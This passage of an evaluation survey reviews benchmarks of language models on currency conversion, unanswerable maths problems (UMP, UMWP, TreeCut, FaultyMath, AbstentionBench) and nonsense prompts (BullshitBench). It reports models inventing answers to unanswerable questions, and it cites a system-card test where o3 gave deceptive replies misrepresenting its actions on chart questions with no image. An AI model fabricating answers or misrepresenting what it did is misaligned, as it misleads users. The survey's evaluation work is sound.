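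The overall drop in accuracy is even harder to attribute to currency, because names, foods and relatives changed at the same time. Some of these changes affect what a problem means. In one problem, a man gives his wife a holiday and the tickets cost 5,000 dollars each. Most readers assume that the couple travel together and need two tickets. In the version where the gift is for a father-in-law, GPT-4o assumed one traveller, and the team counted this as an error, although it seems a reasonable interpretation.

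The team had a language model sort 18,887 wrong answers by type of mistake and checked 50 of them by hand. The model classified 746 of the answers (4%) as unit or currency errors. None of these were on the original problems, and each of the new versions had between 97 and 146. Faulty reasoning accounted for 55% of all the errors and miscalculation for 35%.

The total is best treated as approximate because it includes 3,276 wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B, almost exactly as many as from the much weaker 8B model. The larger model's reported accuracy of about 88% implies only about 1,000. Even so, the 746 errors about units or currency are less than 1% of the roughly 100,000 attempts (14 models on six new versions of 1,198 problems). About a third of the problems involve money or trade, and if all of these errors fell on those problems, the rate would still be only around 2%. Unfamiliar currency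 names seem to have caused mistakes in these models, which date from early 2025 or before, but only rarely.

### Giving a figure in another currency

Language models have much more trouble answering in a currency other than the one in which they learned a fact. The first tests of this kind used physical units. In 2022, Sungjin Park, Seungwoo Ryu and Edward Choi found that small models had difficulty with comparisons across measurement systems. In 2024, Xu and colleagues included units of measurement in *NUMCoT*, alongside the number words described earlier. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to larger models and to money.

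The researchers asked seven open models for the 2021 GDP per person of 148 countries in each of 112 currencies, for a total of 16,576 questions. One example is "What is GDP per capita for Australia in 2021 in JPY?" Three of the models, from the Llama and Qwen families, had at least 70 billion parameters, and the other four were smaller. The researchers instructed the models to reply with only a number.

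The team scored each answer by how close it was to the true value, because the models were estimating and requiring an exact match would have been too strict. An answer that was off by 24% scored 76, and one off by 100% or more scored zero. Exchange rates moved during 2021, so the team used whichever of that year's monthly averages was most favourable to the model.

| Currency of the answer | Average of seven models | Llama 3.3 70B |
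|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 63 | 72 |
| Euro | 53 | 62 |
| Pound sterling | 47 | 59 |
| New Zealand dollar | 39 | 64 |
| Uzbek som | 1 | 6 |
| Sudanese pound | 1 | 3 |

The models gave GDP figures most accurately in dollars. When the prompt didn't specify a currency, they answered in dollars 80% of the time. The three largest models scored an average of 43 in the currencies of high-income countries, 34 points higher than in those of low-income countries. Writing the prompt in the matching language didn't remove the problem. Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars when asked in Korean.

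Part of the difference between currencies comes from the scoring. Suppose a model gives the dollar figure as if it were euros. A dollar was worth about 0.85 euros in 2021, so the answer is only 18% too high and can still score 82. If the model makes the same mistake in Uzbek som, at more than 10,000 to the dollar, the score is almost zero. The low score is fair, since an answer that is wrong by a factor of 10,000 is useless. But the gap in scores doesn't show that the model knows the euro's exchange rate much better than the som's.

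The same study included questions about food prices and distances between cities. In countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on prices per kilogram but 29 on prices per pound. A kilogram is always about 2.2 pounds, and that fact certainly appears many times in the training data of a model this size. The model scored higher on distances, with 75 in kilometres and 71 in miles, perhaps because texts often give the same distance in both units.

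### What step-by-step reasoning recovered

To answer in yen, a model has to recall the figure in dollars, recall the exchange rate and multiply. If it can reply only with a number, it has to do all three before it writes anything. Bui and colleagues tried two ways of separating the steps. In one, they asked the model to explain briefly before it answered. In the other, they asked a separate question for each step and included the result in the next question.

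| Method | Large models | Small models | Extra cost, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 72% lower | 77% lower | none |
| Explain, then answer | 1% higher | 44% lower | 302% |
| One question per step | no difference | 31% lower | 189% |

The percentages for large and small models compare their scores in other currencies with their dollar scores when they gave only a number. When they gave an explanation first, the large models did as well in other currencies as they had in dollars, while the small models recovered only part of the loss. Neither method gave the models new information, so the large models must already have known enough about the exchange rates and failed because they had no room to use what they knew.

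These results fit with those of the reasoning version of Qwen3, which converted centimetres to millimetres in writing, and with the gains from written procedures on fractions. A test that allows only a number in reply measures something different from what most users of a current model will see. Both kinds of result are legitimate, but a report on the test has to state whether replies were limited to a number.

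Bui and colleagues emphasise the cost of this remedy. In 91% of the explanations about currency, the model started from an amount in dollars and converted it. Someone who wants an answer in Eritrean nakfa therefore pays for a conversion that a dollar user doesn't need, and people who use the less common currencies are often poorer. Bui and colleagues also point out that a dedicated conversion tool would work better than a model's memory. The tool would supply the rate and do the multiplication, but the model would still have to identify when to use it.

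### Currency in questions of preference

Some questions about money have no right answer. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two hotel rooms for a user. The rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night and differed in their view, floor, cancellation terms and other features. From 240 such choices, they estimated how much each feature was worth to the model by dividing the feature's influence on the choice by that of the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied that a harbour view was worth 264 Hong Kong dollars, compared with 771 for people in an earlier study.

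In the pool problem, a tester can replace "dollars" with "gourdes", leave the number alone and expect the same number back. Here, though, replacing "HK$1,600" with "US$1,600" makes the room almost eight times as expensive, so a sensible assistant should be more willing to choose the cheaper room. To check that the currency itself doesn't matter, the tester has to convert every price at the same exchange rate. The choices should then stay the same, and the estimated value of a view should convert at that rate too.

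Two of their findings matter for such a check. Models would pay more for a feature when the prompt described it at greater length. Llama 3.3 70B would pay 1,874 Hong Kong dollars for access to the hotel club, but only 864 when the prompt left out a clause about breakfast and cocktails. Several smaller models tended to choose the first room whatever it offered. If such a model makes the same choices in two currencies, that doesn't show it converts well, because it may be ignoring the price.

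### Adding dollars and euros

None of these three studies asks for the total of amounts in two currencies. An example of such a question is "I have 5 dollars and 4 euros; how much is that?" If *r* is the price of one euro in dollars, the total in dollars is

5 + 4*r*

At a rate of 1.10 the total is 9.40 dollars, and at 1.20 it is 9.80. The question doesn't include *r*, so it has no single answer. The currency of the answer is also unspecified. In euros, the total is 4 + 5/*r*, which is 8.55 at the first rate and 8.17 at the second. And the user might be in Canada or Australia and mean a different dollar.

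A model could give at least four kinds of reply. The table shows how each fares under three reasonable grading rules, assuming an exchange rate of 1.10 on the day of the test.

| Reply | Total within 1% | Total with its rate and date | Must ask for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9" | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| "About $9.40" | right | wrong | wrong |
| "About $9.40, at today's rate of $1.10 per euro" | right | right | wrong |
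| "Which exchange rate should I use?" | wrong | wrong | right |

Only the first reply is wrong under every rule, because the total is neither 9 dollars nor 9 euros. Whether the other three are correct depends on which rule the tester uses. A model that always gives the third reply would score 100% under two of the rules and zero under the last. A tester who chooses the rule after seeing the replies can therefore pick the one that gives the result they want.

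The choice should depend on what the user needs the figure for. For someone emptying their pockets after a trip, the third reply is probably best because it gives a usable figure immediately, and the user can correct it if the rate is wrong. For someone writing an invoice, a few cents matter and the parties may have agreed on a rate, so it makes sense to ask. The second reply is weaker in both cases because the user can't tell where the figure came from. A model without internet access may be using a rate from its training data, a year or more out of date.

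Testers should therefore record whether the model could look up an exchange rate, because the same sentence can be right with a search tool and unfounded without one. With the tool, a model has little reason to ask a casual user for a rate, and testers can easily check the rate it states against the market on that day. Without the tool, it can't honestly write "today's rate", and a good reply would say that the rate is an assumption.

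The tolerance needs the same care. If the tester accepts any total within 5%, a model that adds 5 dollars and 4 euros and replies "9" passes at a rate of 1.10, because 9 is only 4.3% below the correct 9.40. It would score about 96 out of 100 on Bui and colleagues' scale. Dollars and yen are better than dollars and euros for detecting a model that doesn't convert, because a dollar and a euro are worth nearly the same. At the average rate for 2021, about 110 yen to the dollar, 5 dollars and 400 yen come to about 8.64 dollars. A model that just adds the numbers would answer 405, which is outside any reasonable tolerance.

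A few variants help to find out why a model gave the reply it did:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How many metres are 5 feet and 4 metres together? | 5.52 |
| At $1.10 per euro, how many dollars are 5 dollars and 4 euros? | 9.40 |
| How many dollars are 5 dollars and 4 euros? | 5 + 4*r* |
| What do 5 kilograms and 4 metres add up to? | no total exists |

The first two questions are controls. A foot is exactly 0.3048 metres, and a model should be able to supply that conversion factor without requesting it. If its response to the second question is a request for the exchange rate, it has missed information in the prompt, and the tester should count a false alarm. A model that handles both of these but answers "9" to the third can convert and add, but it failed to recognise that the third question required a conversion. An exchange rate between dollars and euros would make the third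 question answerable, but no further information would help with the last, because kilograms can't be converted into metres.

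## Building questions that have no answer

Testers usually make an unanswerable question by changing an ordinary one as little as they can. Most unanswerable questions in tests are therefore harder to spot than "What is the total of 5 kilograms and 4 metres?", which clearly has no answer.

### Seven ways to make one

| What the tester does | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a needed fact | Anna is 3 years older than Ben. How old is Anna? | Ben's age is missing |
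| Adds a contradiction | A class of 20 has 12 girls and 11 boys. What fraction are girls? | 12 and 11 make 23 |
| Describes an impossible situation | A hamster has 4 kittens a year. How many does it have in 3 years? | Hamsters don't have kittens |
| Misuses a unit | A rope is 40 grams long. How long are 3 such ropes? | Grams don't measure length |
| Assumes something false | Who was president of the United States in 1600? | The country didn't exist |
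| Joins terms that don't combine | How many rainbows does it take to jump from Hawaii to seventeen? | Seventeen isn't a place |
| Asks what nobody knows | How many fish were in the Atlantic at noon on 1 January 1900? | Nobody counted them |

The best reply depends on why the question has no answer. If a fact is missing, such as Ben's age, the model can ask the user for it. If two facts conflict, the user has to say which one is wrong. If nothing the user could add would settle the answer, as with the number of fish, the model could still give a rough estimate and label it as one. If the terms don't make sense together, as in BullshitBench, the model can do little except explain the problem.

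These kinds overlap. A question about kittens born to a hamster describes an impossible situation, but it also contains the false assumption that hamsters have kittens. Two research teams can therefore put the same question in different categories, which makes their results harder to compare.

### Two collections of faulty school problems

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) defined five types of faulty mathematics problem in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* and built a benchmark of 150 such problems, called Unreasonable Math Problems (UMP). Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark to 1,129 problems in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, pairing each with the sound problem it came from.

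Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, made a larger collection, UMWP, with 2,600 unanswerable questions and 2,600 answerable ones. They also used five categories, but not the same five:

| Fault | Type in UMP | Category in UMWP, with its share |
|---|---|---|
| A needed fact is absent or vague | Undefined variables | Key information missing (32%), ambiguous key information (49%), unrelated object (4%) |
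| Two facts conflict | Inconsistent conditions | none |
| The situation is impossible | Illogical scenarios | Unrealistic conditions (11%) |
| The mathematics assumes something false | Incorrect assumptions | Unrealistic conditions |
| A unit is wrong | Misinterpretation of units | none |
| The text contains no full question | none | Question missing (5%) |

UMP and UMWP overlap most clearly in problems with missing facts. In one UMWP question, Mark has 50% more points than Eric, Samanta has 8 more than Mark, and the model has to give their total without knowing anyone's score. In UMP, Eric's score would count as an undefined variable. Both also include impossible amounts, such as a fractional number of people, which UMP classifies as incorrect assumptions and UMWP as unrealistic conditions.

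Some questions have more than one fault. UMWP's example of a missing question ends with just "How many?", but it also has a baker who makes 13 cakes and sells 91 of them.

UMWP and UMP contain very different mixes of unanswerable questions. About 85% of UMWP's lack a necessary fact, compared with only about 12% of UMP's. In UMP, 39% make a false assumption and 29% contain a contradiction. (Ma and colleagues put contradictions at 41%, but they give equal weight to four sources, two of which supplied only 42 problems between them.) A model that is good at spotting contradictions but bad at spotting missing facts would therefore score much better on UMP than on UMWP.

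Some of the faults are easy to repair. One UMWP question gives the cost and selling price of oranges, then asks for the profit on each apple. The profit on an orange is 10 cents, and most people would guess that "apple" is a slip. In another, Jack gets "some" emails in the morning and 13 later in the day, and the model has to say how many more he got later than in the morning. "13 minus the number he got in the morning" is a good reply, much like 5 + 4*r* for the dollars and euros. Sun and colleagues counted a formula like this as a sign that the model had recognised the question as unanswerable.

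Five volunteers averaged an F1 score of 93 out of 100 on a sample of 200 questions, and GPT-4, the best model tested, scored 85. A missed fault or a false alarm lowers the F1 score.

### One changed number

A small edit can create a fault. In a problem from the 2026 version of UMP, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds of it on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him $800. In the faulty version, he donates three-quarters of the rest, so he has only $500 left and can't give his daughter $700.

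Ma and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, write the faulty versions following a set of rules. They kept only those whose wording stayed close to the original, then checked each by hand and discarded or revised any whose fault was too obvious. They had removed giveaways such as "-3 people" from the 2024 version for the same reason.

Zaid's case also shows how hard it is to write a question that strictly has no answer. If his bank allows overdrafts, a balance of minus $200 is possible. A reply that he would be $200 short answers the question and points out the problem, so a grader should accept it. The benchmark is meant to catch mistakes like replying that he has "-$200 left" with no comment.

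### TreeCut: removing one link in a chain of prices

When testers edit existing problems, the originals may already be in the models' training text, and somebody has to check every edit. Ouyang (2025), in *TREECUT*, avoided both difficulties by generating new problems with a program. (This is Jialin Ouyang, not the Ouyang who led the work on InstructGPT.)

The program chooses some menu items and secretly assigns each a whole-number price between 5 and 15 dollars. It then arranges them in a tree, a set of points, or nodes, joined by links so that there is exactly one path between any two nodes. Every node is an item except one, called the root. A link from the root to an item gives that item's price, and a link between two items shows how their prices are related. The program turns every link into a sentence and asks for the price of one item.

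Here is a small tree of this kind:

| Link | Sentence in the problem | Price it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Root to tea | A tea costs 6 dollars. | Tea: 6 |
| Tea to soup | 2 soups cost 4 dollars more than 2 teas. | Soup: 8 |
| Soup to salad | A salad costs 5 dollars less than 2 soups. | Salad: 11 |
| Tea to cake | A cake costs 3 dollars more than a tea. | Cake: 9 |

The question is "How much does a salad cost?" The path runs from the root through tea and soup to salad. Two teas cost 12 dollars, so two soups cost 16, and a salad costs 16 − 5 = 11. The cake is on a side branch and doesn't affect the answer.

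To make the problem unanswerable, the program deletes one link on the path. Suppose it deletes the sentence that relates soups to teas. All that remains about the salad is

salad = 2 × soup − 5

A soup and a salad could cost 7 and 9 dollars, 8 and 11, or 9 and 13. Each pair fits everything the problem still states. The prices of tea and cake are known, but no sentence connects either to the price of soup. A model that assumed soup costs the same as tea would answer 7.

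As a second control, a tester could delete the sentence about cake, which would leave the answer at 11. A model that replied "unknown" to that version would be reacting to something other than a missing premise.

### How often models invented a price

Ouyang tested six models on 100 unanswerable problems at each of four depths, where depth is the number of links from the root to the item in question. In the prompt, Ouyang told the models to answer "unknown" if they didn't have enough information. Ouyang also gave them the answerable versions.

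| Depth | GPT-4o: solved when answerable | GPT-4o: invented a price | o3-mini: solved when answerable | o3-mini: invented a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 14% | 100% | 42% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 100% | 23% |
| 6 | 85% | 45% | 100% | 18% |
| 8 | 84% | 61% | 100% | 23% |

The worst rates in this comparison were 61% for GPT-4o and 42% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. At depth 8, GPT-4o solved 84% of the answerable problems but recognised 39% of the unanswerable ones. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points, such as o3-mini's 18% and 23%, may be due to chance.

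Ouyang also varied the position of the missing link at depth 8. GPT-4o invented a price more than 70% of the time when five links separated the cut from the item in question, compared with 61% in the main comparison. The rate was below 50% when the cut was near either end of the path. Side branches and longer names, such as "a burger at Bistro Nice" instead of "a burger", raised the rate.

The longer names help to explain why o3-mini did worst on the shortest problems. In one of them, a pizza and three lasagnas at one restaurant cost 48 dollars, and the task is to find the price of a lasagna there. At a second restaurant, a lasagna costs 6 dollars and a pizza works out at 15. The model wrote that dishes with the same name usually cost the same everywhere in such puzzles, so it used 15 dollars for the first restaurant's pizza and got 11 for the lasagna. But by that assumption the lasagna should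 cost 6 dollars, so the answer contradicts it. Ouyang read 20 of o3-mini's wrong replies at this depth and found the same mistake in all of them.

In both of GPT-4o's printed mistakes, by contrast, the model confused an item at one restaurant with the item of the same name at another, apparently without detecting the mix-up. The percentages count both kinds of reply as hallucinations, although o3-mini stated its assumption and a careful user could have rejected it.

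### The price of feathers and gold

*From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example whose fault is harder to describe than it seems. Eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932 together, as do fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold. How much do five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold cost?

GPT-4-Turbo answered $5,825, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered $1,160 and Qwen 1.5 72B answered $3,883.33. Three different prices might suggest that the problem leaves the answer open, as the cut tree does, but the algebra allows only one. If *f* is the price of a pound of feathers and *g* the price of an ounce of gold, then

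8*f* + 2*g* = 932

14*f* + 3*g* = 932

The first equation gives *g* = 466 − 4*f*. Putting this into the second gives 2*f* + 1,398 = 932, so *f* = −233 and *g* = 1,398. Five of each then cost 5 × (1,398 − 233) = $5,825, which is GPT-4-Turbo's answer.

The fault is that the shop would have to pay customers $233 for every pound of feathers they took. A reader can see that something is wrong without solving the equations, because the second purchase contains more of both goods and costs the same. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

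6*f* + *g* = 0

If neither price is negative, both must be zero, and then no purchase could cost $932. The equations have a single solution, but it includes a negative price, so the problem has no realistic answer.

The other two answers don't satisfy the equations. A total of $1,160 fits the first purchase only if a pound of feathers costs $78 and an ounce of gold costs $154, but then the second purchase would cost $1,554. For $3,883.33 to be right, the two would have to cost about $777 together, and two of each would already come to more than $932. A grader who only checks whether a model noticed the fault would mark all three replies wrong, even though GPT-4-Turbo did the algebra correctly.

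A tester can turn this question into an answerable control by changing one number. If the second purchase costs $1,402 instead of $932, feathers cost $2 a pound, gold costs $458 an ounce, and the answer is $2,300.

### What it took to find 363 faulty problems

FaultyMath is a set of 363 questions like the feathers problem. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 valid problems so that they couldn't be solved. GPT-4 then tried to solve each rewrite, read an explanation of its fault, and judged whether the fault was real and whether it had missed it at first. The team kept the 635 problems for which GPT-4 answered yes to both. When people checked these, they found that 272 could be solved after all, so a test built on GPT-4's judgment alone would have had answers to more than two-fifths of its "unanswerable" questions.

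Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of ten models, identified a third of the faults without a hint. GPT-4 identified 31% and Llama 3 70B 7%. These rates are low partly because the team had kept only problems whose faults GPT-4 had missed by its own assessment.

When the prompt correctly hinted that the problem was faulty, Gemini's rate rose to 96% and Claude 3 Opus's from 28% to 87%. This suggests the models could often recognise a fault once they were looking for one. But a model that agreed with every hint would also score well, so these scores need to be read with the models' explanations. Rahman and colleagues report that Gemini consistently explained the faults correctly when it recognised them.

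### Taking away the image

The same method works outside arithmetic. A tester can remove the attachment from a request to summarise it, or the patient's age from a question about a dose.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a test of this kind. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. A model should then reply that it can't see a chart. OpenAI measured how often models instead gave a deceptive response, meaning one that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

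| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with no image: deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The improvement on missing images is very large, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on similar cases. It removed important content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. One example OpenAI gives is a question about an absent image. The gain on AbstentionBench, which covers many more kinds of unanswerable question, was only nine points. The model seems to have learned from this training to recognise absent images much better than missing information in general.

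The missing-image test also needs a control that asks the same question with the chart restored. Without it, a model that always claimed it couldn't see an image would pass, because it would never invent a reading from a missing chart. OpenAI's results table reports only the version without images.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) suggests that progress since then has been uneven. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5.2 on criteria that doctors agreed on, but it asked for much less context. OpenAI lists weaker context-seeking "when information may be missing" among GPT-5.4's main weaknesses.

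### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench*, in the second row of that table, is the broadest benchmark of its kind. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 in which abstention was sometimes the right response, and made three more from well-known tests of mathematics and science. The resulting 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones.

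They sorted the questions into six groups:

| Group | What makes it unanswerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists | How many fish were in the Atlantic in 1900? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Who was US president in 1600? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won the latest World Series? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on one's viewpoint | Is a harbour view worth the money? |
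| Underspecified context | The background lacks a key fact | What does a salad cost, in the cut tree? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | How much is 5 dollars? |

The examples here are illustrations, not items from the benchmark. The groups for unknown answers, stale answers and subjective questions have no counterpart in UMP or UMWP, and such cases cannot easily arise in a self-contained school problem. Whether an answer is stale also depends on the model, so the same question can be answerable for a new model and unanswerable for an older one.

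Kirichenko and colleagues made their three new datasets by taking questions with some background text and deleting everything before the final question. The school problem about Natalia's clips would be reduced to "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether in April and May?" This cut is much cruder than one in TreeCut. A reader can see at once that the numbers are missing, so a model that still gives a number has missed an obvious gap or made up the rest of the problem.

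Among the 20 models tested, performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. No model was the best on every dataset. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones in the same family.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that other teams had trained them from. Surprisingly, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even though they were better at answerable questions. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy but made their abstention even worse.

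That general claim rests on only two pairs of models, but a newer study supports it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models, using a prompt that warned them information might be missing. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the reasoning versions.

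Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the replies of 83 participants. They recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. Their task was easier in one respect, because they had seen examples of both kinds and had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything.

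### Why UMP seems to disagree

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on UMP. Llama 3.1 8B scored 22 out of 100 for recognising faults, while a Llama-based reasoning model of the same size from DeepSeek's R1 series scored 63. AbstentionBench found the opposite for the larger Llama-based R1 model.

The kind of fault in the questions may explain this. Zaid's problem looks normal until someone works out that he has $500 left and has to give away $700. The more carefully a model calculates, the more likely it is to reach that impossible result. But if the price of the soup is missing, a model can assume one and finish the calculation without reaching a contradiction. Since most of UMP consists of contradictions and false assumptions, and two of AbstentionBench's six groups consist of underspecified questions, longer reasoning could help on UMP and hurt on AbstentionBench.

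No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The two benchmarks also grade replies differently, and AbstentionBench usually limited replies to 4,000 tokens. On UMP's faulty problems, reasoning models often repeated the same reasoning. In the example Ma and colleagues print, the model kept correcting itself for more than 14,000 tokens in its reply to Zaid's faulty problem. A 4,000-token limit would cut off a reply like that before it reached any conclusion.

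### Abstention rates in 2026

The most recent comparison with overall rates is *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026). In it, frontier models abstained on 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified questions, although they answered most of the complete questions correctly.

The lowest rate in that range, 18.6%, is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and the next model they describe in detail, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, abstained on 21.1%. Both are fairly small open models, and neither was among the strongest available in 2026, so the word "frontier" fits them only loosely. Tsvilodub and colleagues' study from September is newer, but its models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. These rates are therefore a poor guide to the largest commercial models of autumn 2026.

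To see where the process fails, Gu and colleagues used a judge model to check whether each model's reasoning mentioned the missing information. They then compared the result with the model's final reply.

| | DeepSeek 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete questions answered correctly | 91.8% | 97.5% |
| Gap mentioned in the reasoning | 45.3% | 52.9% |
| Abstained in the final reply | 18.6% | 21.1% |
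| Abstained when given an instruction to check for gaps | 52.7% | 65.8% |

In more than half of the DeepSeek model's replies, the reasoning did not mention the gap in the question. In roughly another quarter, the reasoning mentioned the gap but the model answered anyway, a pattern that *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports. The model abstained in the rest.

The last row shows how much these rates depend on the prompt. Telling the models to check first whether a question included all the necessary information nearly tripled the DeepSeek model's rate and more than tripled Qwen's. Accuracy on complete questions fell by about three points for both.

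### Telling a failed sum from a missed gap

When a model invents a price for the salad, it may have failed to detect the missing information, or it may have been unable to follow the chain of prices at all. The answerable version helps separate these possibilities because it requires the same arithmetic with no information missing.

| Answerable version | Unanswerable version | Likely explanation |
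|---|---|---|
| Solved | Abstains | The model can do the sum and recognises the gap |
| Solved | Invents an answer | The model can do the sum but misses or ignores the gap |
| Wrong answer | Invents an answer | The model may be unable to do the sum, so the test reveals little about gaps |
| Abstains | Abstains | The model may abstain from anything difficult |

At depth 8, Llama 3.1 8B invented a price for 84% of TreeCut's unanswerable problems, but it solved only 5% of the answerable versions. Because it couldn't do the arithmetic even when an answer existed, the invented prices don't necessarily show a failure to notice missing information. o3-mini solved every answerable problem at every depth, so poor arithmetic can't explain the prices it invented.

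GPT-4o falls in between. Of 100 pairs at depth 8, it solved the answerable version in 84 and recognised the unanswerable version in 39. So in at least 45 pairs (84 minus 39), it solved the answerable version but didn't recognise the unanswerable one.

For this reason, Ma and colleagues scored each model twice. The first score covered all the faulty problems, with full credit for explaining the fault and half credit for a vague or partial explanation. The second covered only the faulty problems whose original version the model could reliably solve.

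| Model | Original problems solved | Fault score, all problems | Fault score, where it solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 60.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.8% | 53.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4% | 26.7 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Grok 3 (reasoning) | 94.2% | 89.1 | 90.1 |

Scores in the last column are less than three points higher than those in the column before it. The difference would be much larger if weak mathematics caused most of the missed faults. Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows this most clearly, because it solved more of the originals than GPT-4o but its score on the faults was less than half of GPT-4o's.

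Another control tests whether the model can recognize a problem's error when asked about it directly. In the 2024 study, Ma and colleagues took 30 false assumptions and 30 misused units, such as grams for length, and asked models whether such statements made sense. GPT-3.5 judged at least 93% of each group correctly. When it had to solve faulty problems step by step, it flagged only 33% of them, compared with 88% when the prompt included an instruction to examine each question critically first. So GPT-3.5 could usually recognize these kinds of error, but often missed them while solving a problem.

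All of these comparisons depend on how closely the control matches. Changing one fraction in Zaid's problem barely affects its length or wording. Deleting all the background, as in the new AbstentionBench datasets, makes the question much shorter, so a model could learn to abstain from short questions without checking what they contain. TreeCut removes only one sentence, but the two versions still differ in difficulty. A model can solve the answerable version by finding one path to the salad. To be sure the unanswerable version has no answer, it has to check that no path exists, which takes more work and gives it more chances to mix up restaurants, as GPT-4o did. Some of GPT-4o's 45 failures may therefore be mistakes in that longer search.

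## Grading the replies: pushback, false alarms and warnings

A program can check whether a model got the price of a salad right, but deciding whether a reply challenged a nonsense question clearly enough takes judgement. A tester who asks only nonsense questions also can't tell a model that spots nonsense from one that objects to everything. BullshitBench, the set of 100 nonsense questions in professional language, is a good example to study because its questions, replies and grading instructions are all public.

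### How BullshitBench works

Peter Gostev of Arena built the test. In its public repository, *bullshit benchmark*, he describes it as measuring whether models challenge nonsensical prompts "instead of confidently answering them". Steel.dev's *Bullshit Benchmark* lists 40 questions on software and 15 each on finance and law, which leaves 30 for medicine and physics. Arena counts 13 techniques for making the nonsense look legitimate.

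Gostev gave an example in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). Models were asked how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from the "indentation style of the code base versus the average variable name length", after controlling for the code repository's age and average file size. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody can meaningfully measure this. Gemini first said that the question didn't strictly make sense, then called both features strong proxies for engineering culture and code quality.

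Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply separately, and the final score is the mean of their grades.

| Grade | What the reply does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage | 2 |
| Amber | Flags some problems but still works with the premise | 1 |
| Red | Treats the question as valid and answers confidently | 0 |

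The indentation question is more sensible than it looks, although Gostev regards Gemini's reply to it as a failure of judgement. Indentation habits differ between programming languages, and release schedules may too, so a statistician could work out how much of the variation is associated with each feature. It is fair to object that the result wouldn't show that indentation causes anything. But Gemini's remark about proxies is defensible, and a grader would not be careless to accept it.

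### Scores by developer

Arena's results from about March 2026 cover 88 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Developer | Best result given | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 multi-agent beta | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
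| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

Arena lists Claude models in the top 11 places, down to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74%, which can't be right if Qwen 3.5 scored 78%. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* lists Claude models in nine of the top ten places and Qwen in the other, which fits the scores better. Arena also reports 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 elsewhere on the same page, perhaps from another reasoning setting.

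The gap between developers opened recently. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before late 2025, every model accepted nonsense at least half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, close to the best OpenAI and Google results of the following spring. OpenAI's models rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

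In a copy of the benchmark's results from October 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max both score 95%, so Anthropic no longer has a clear lead. The best models now miss so few questions that the benchmark can hardly separate them. With only 100 questions, a difference of two or three points may be chance.

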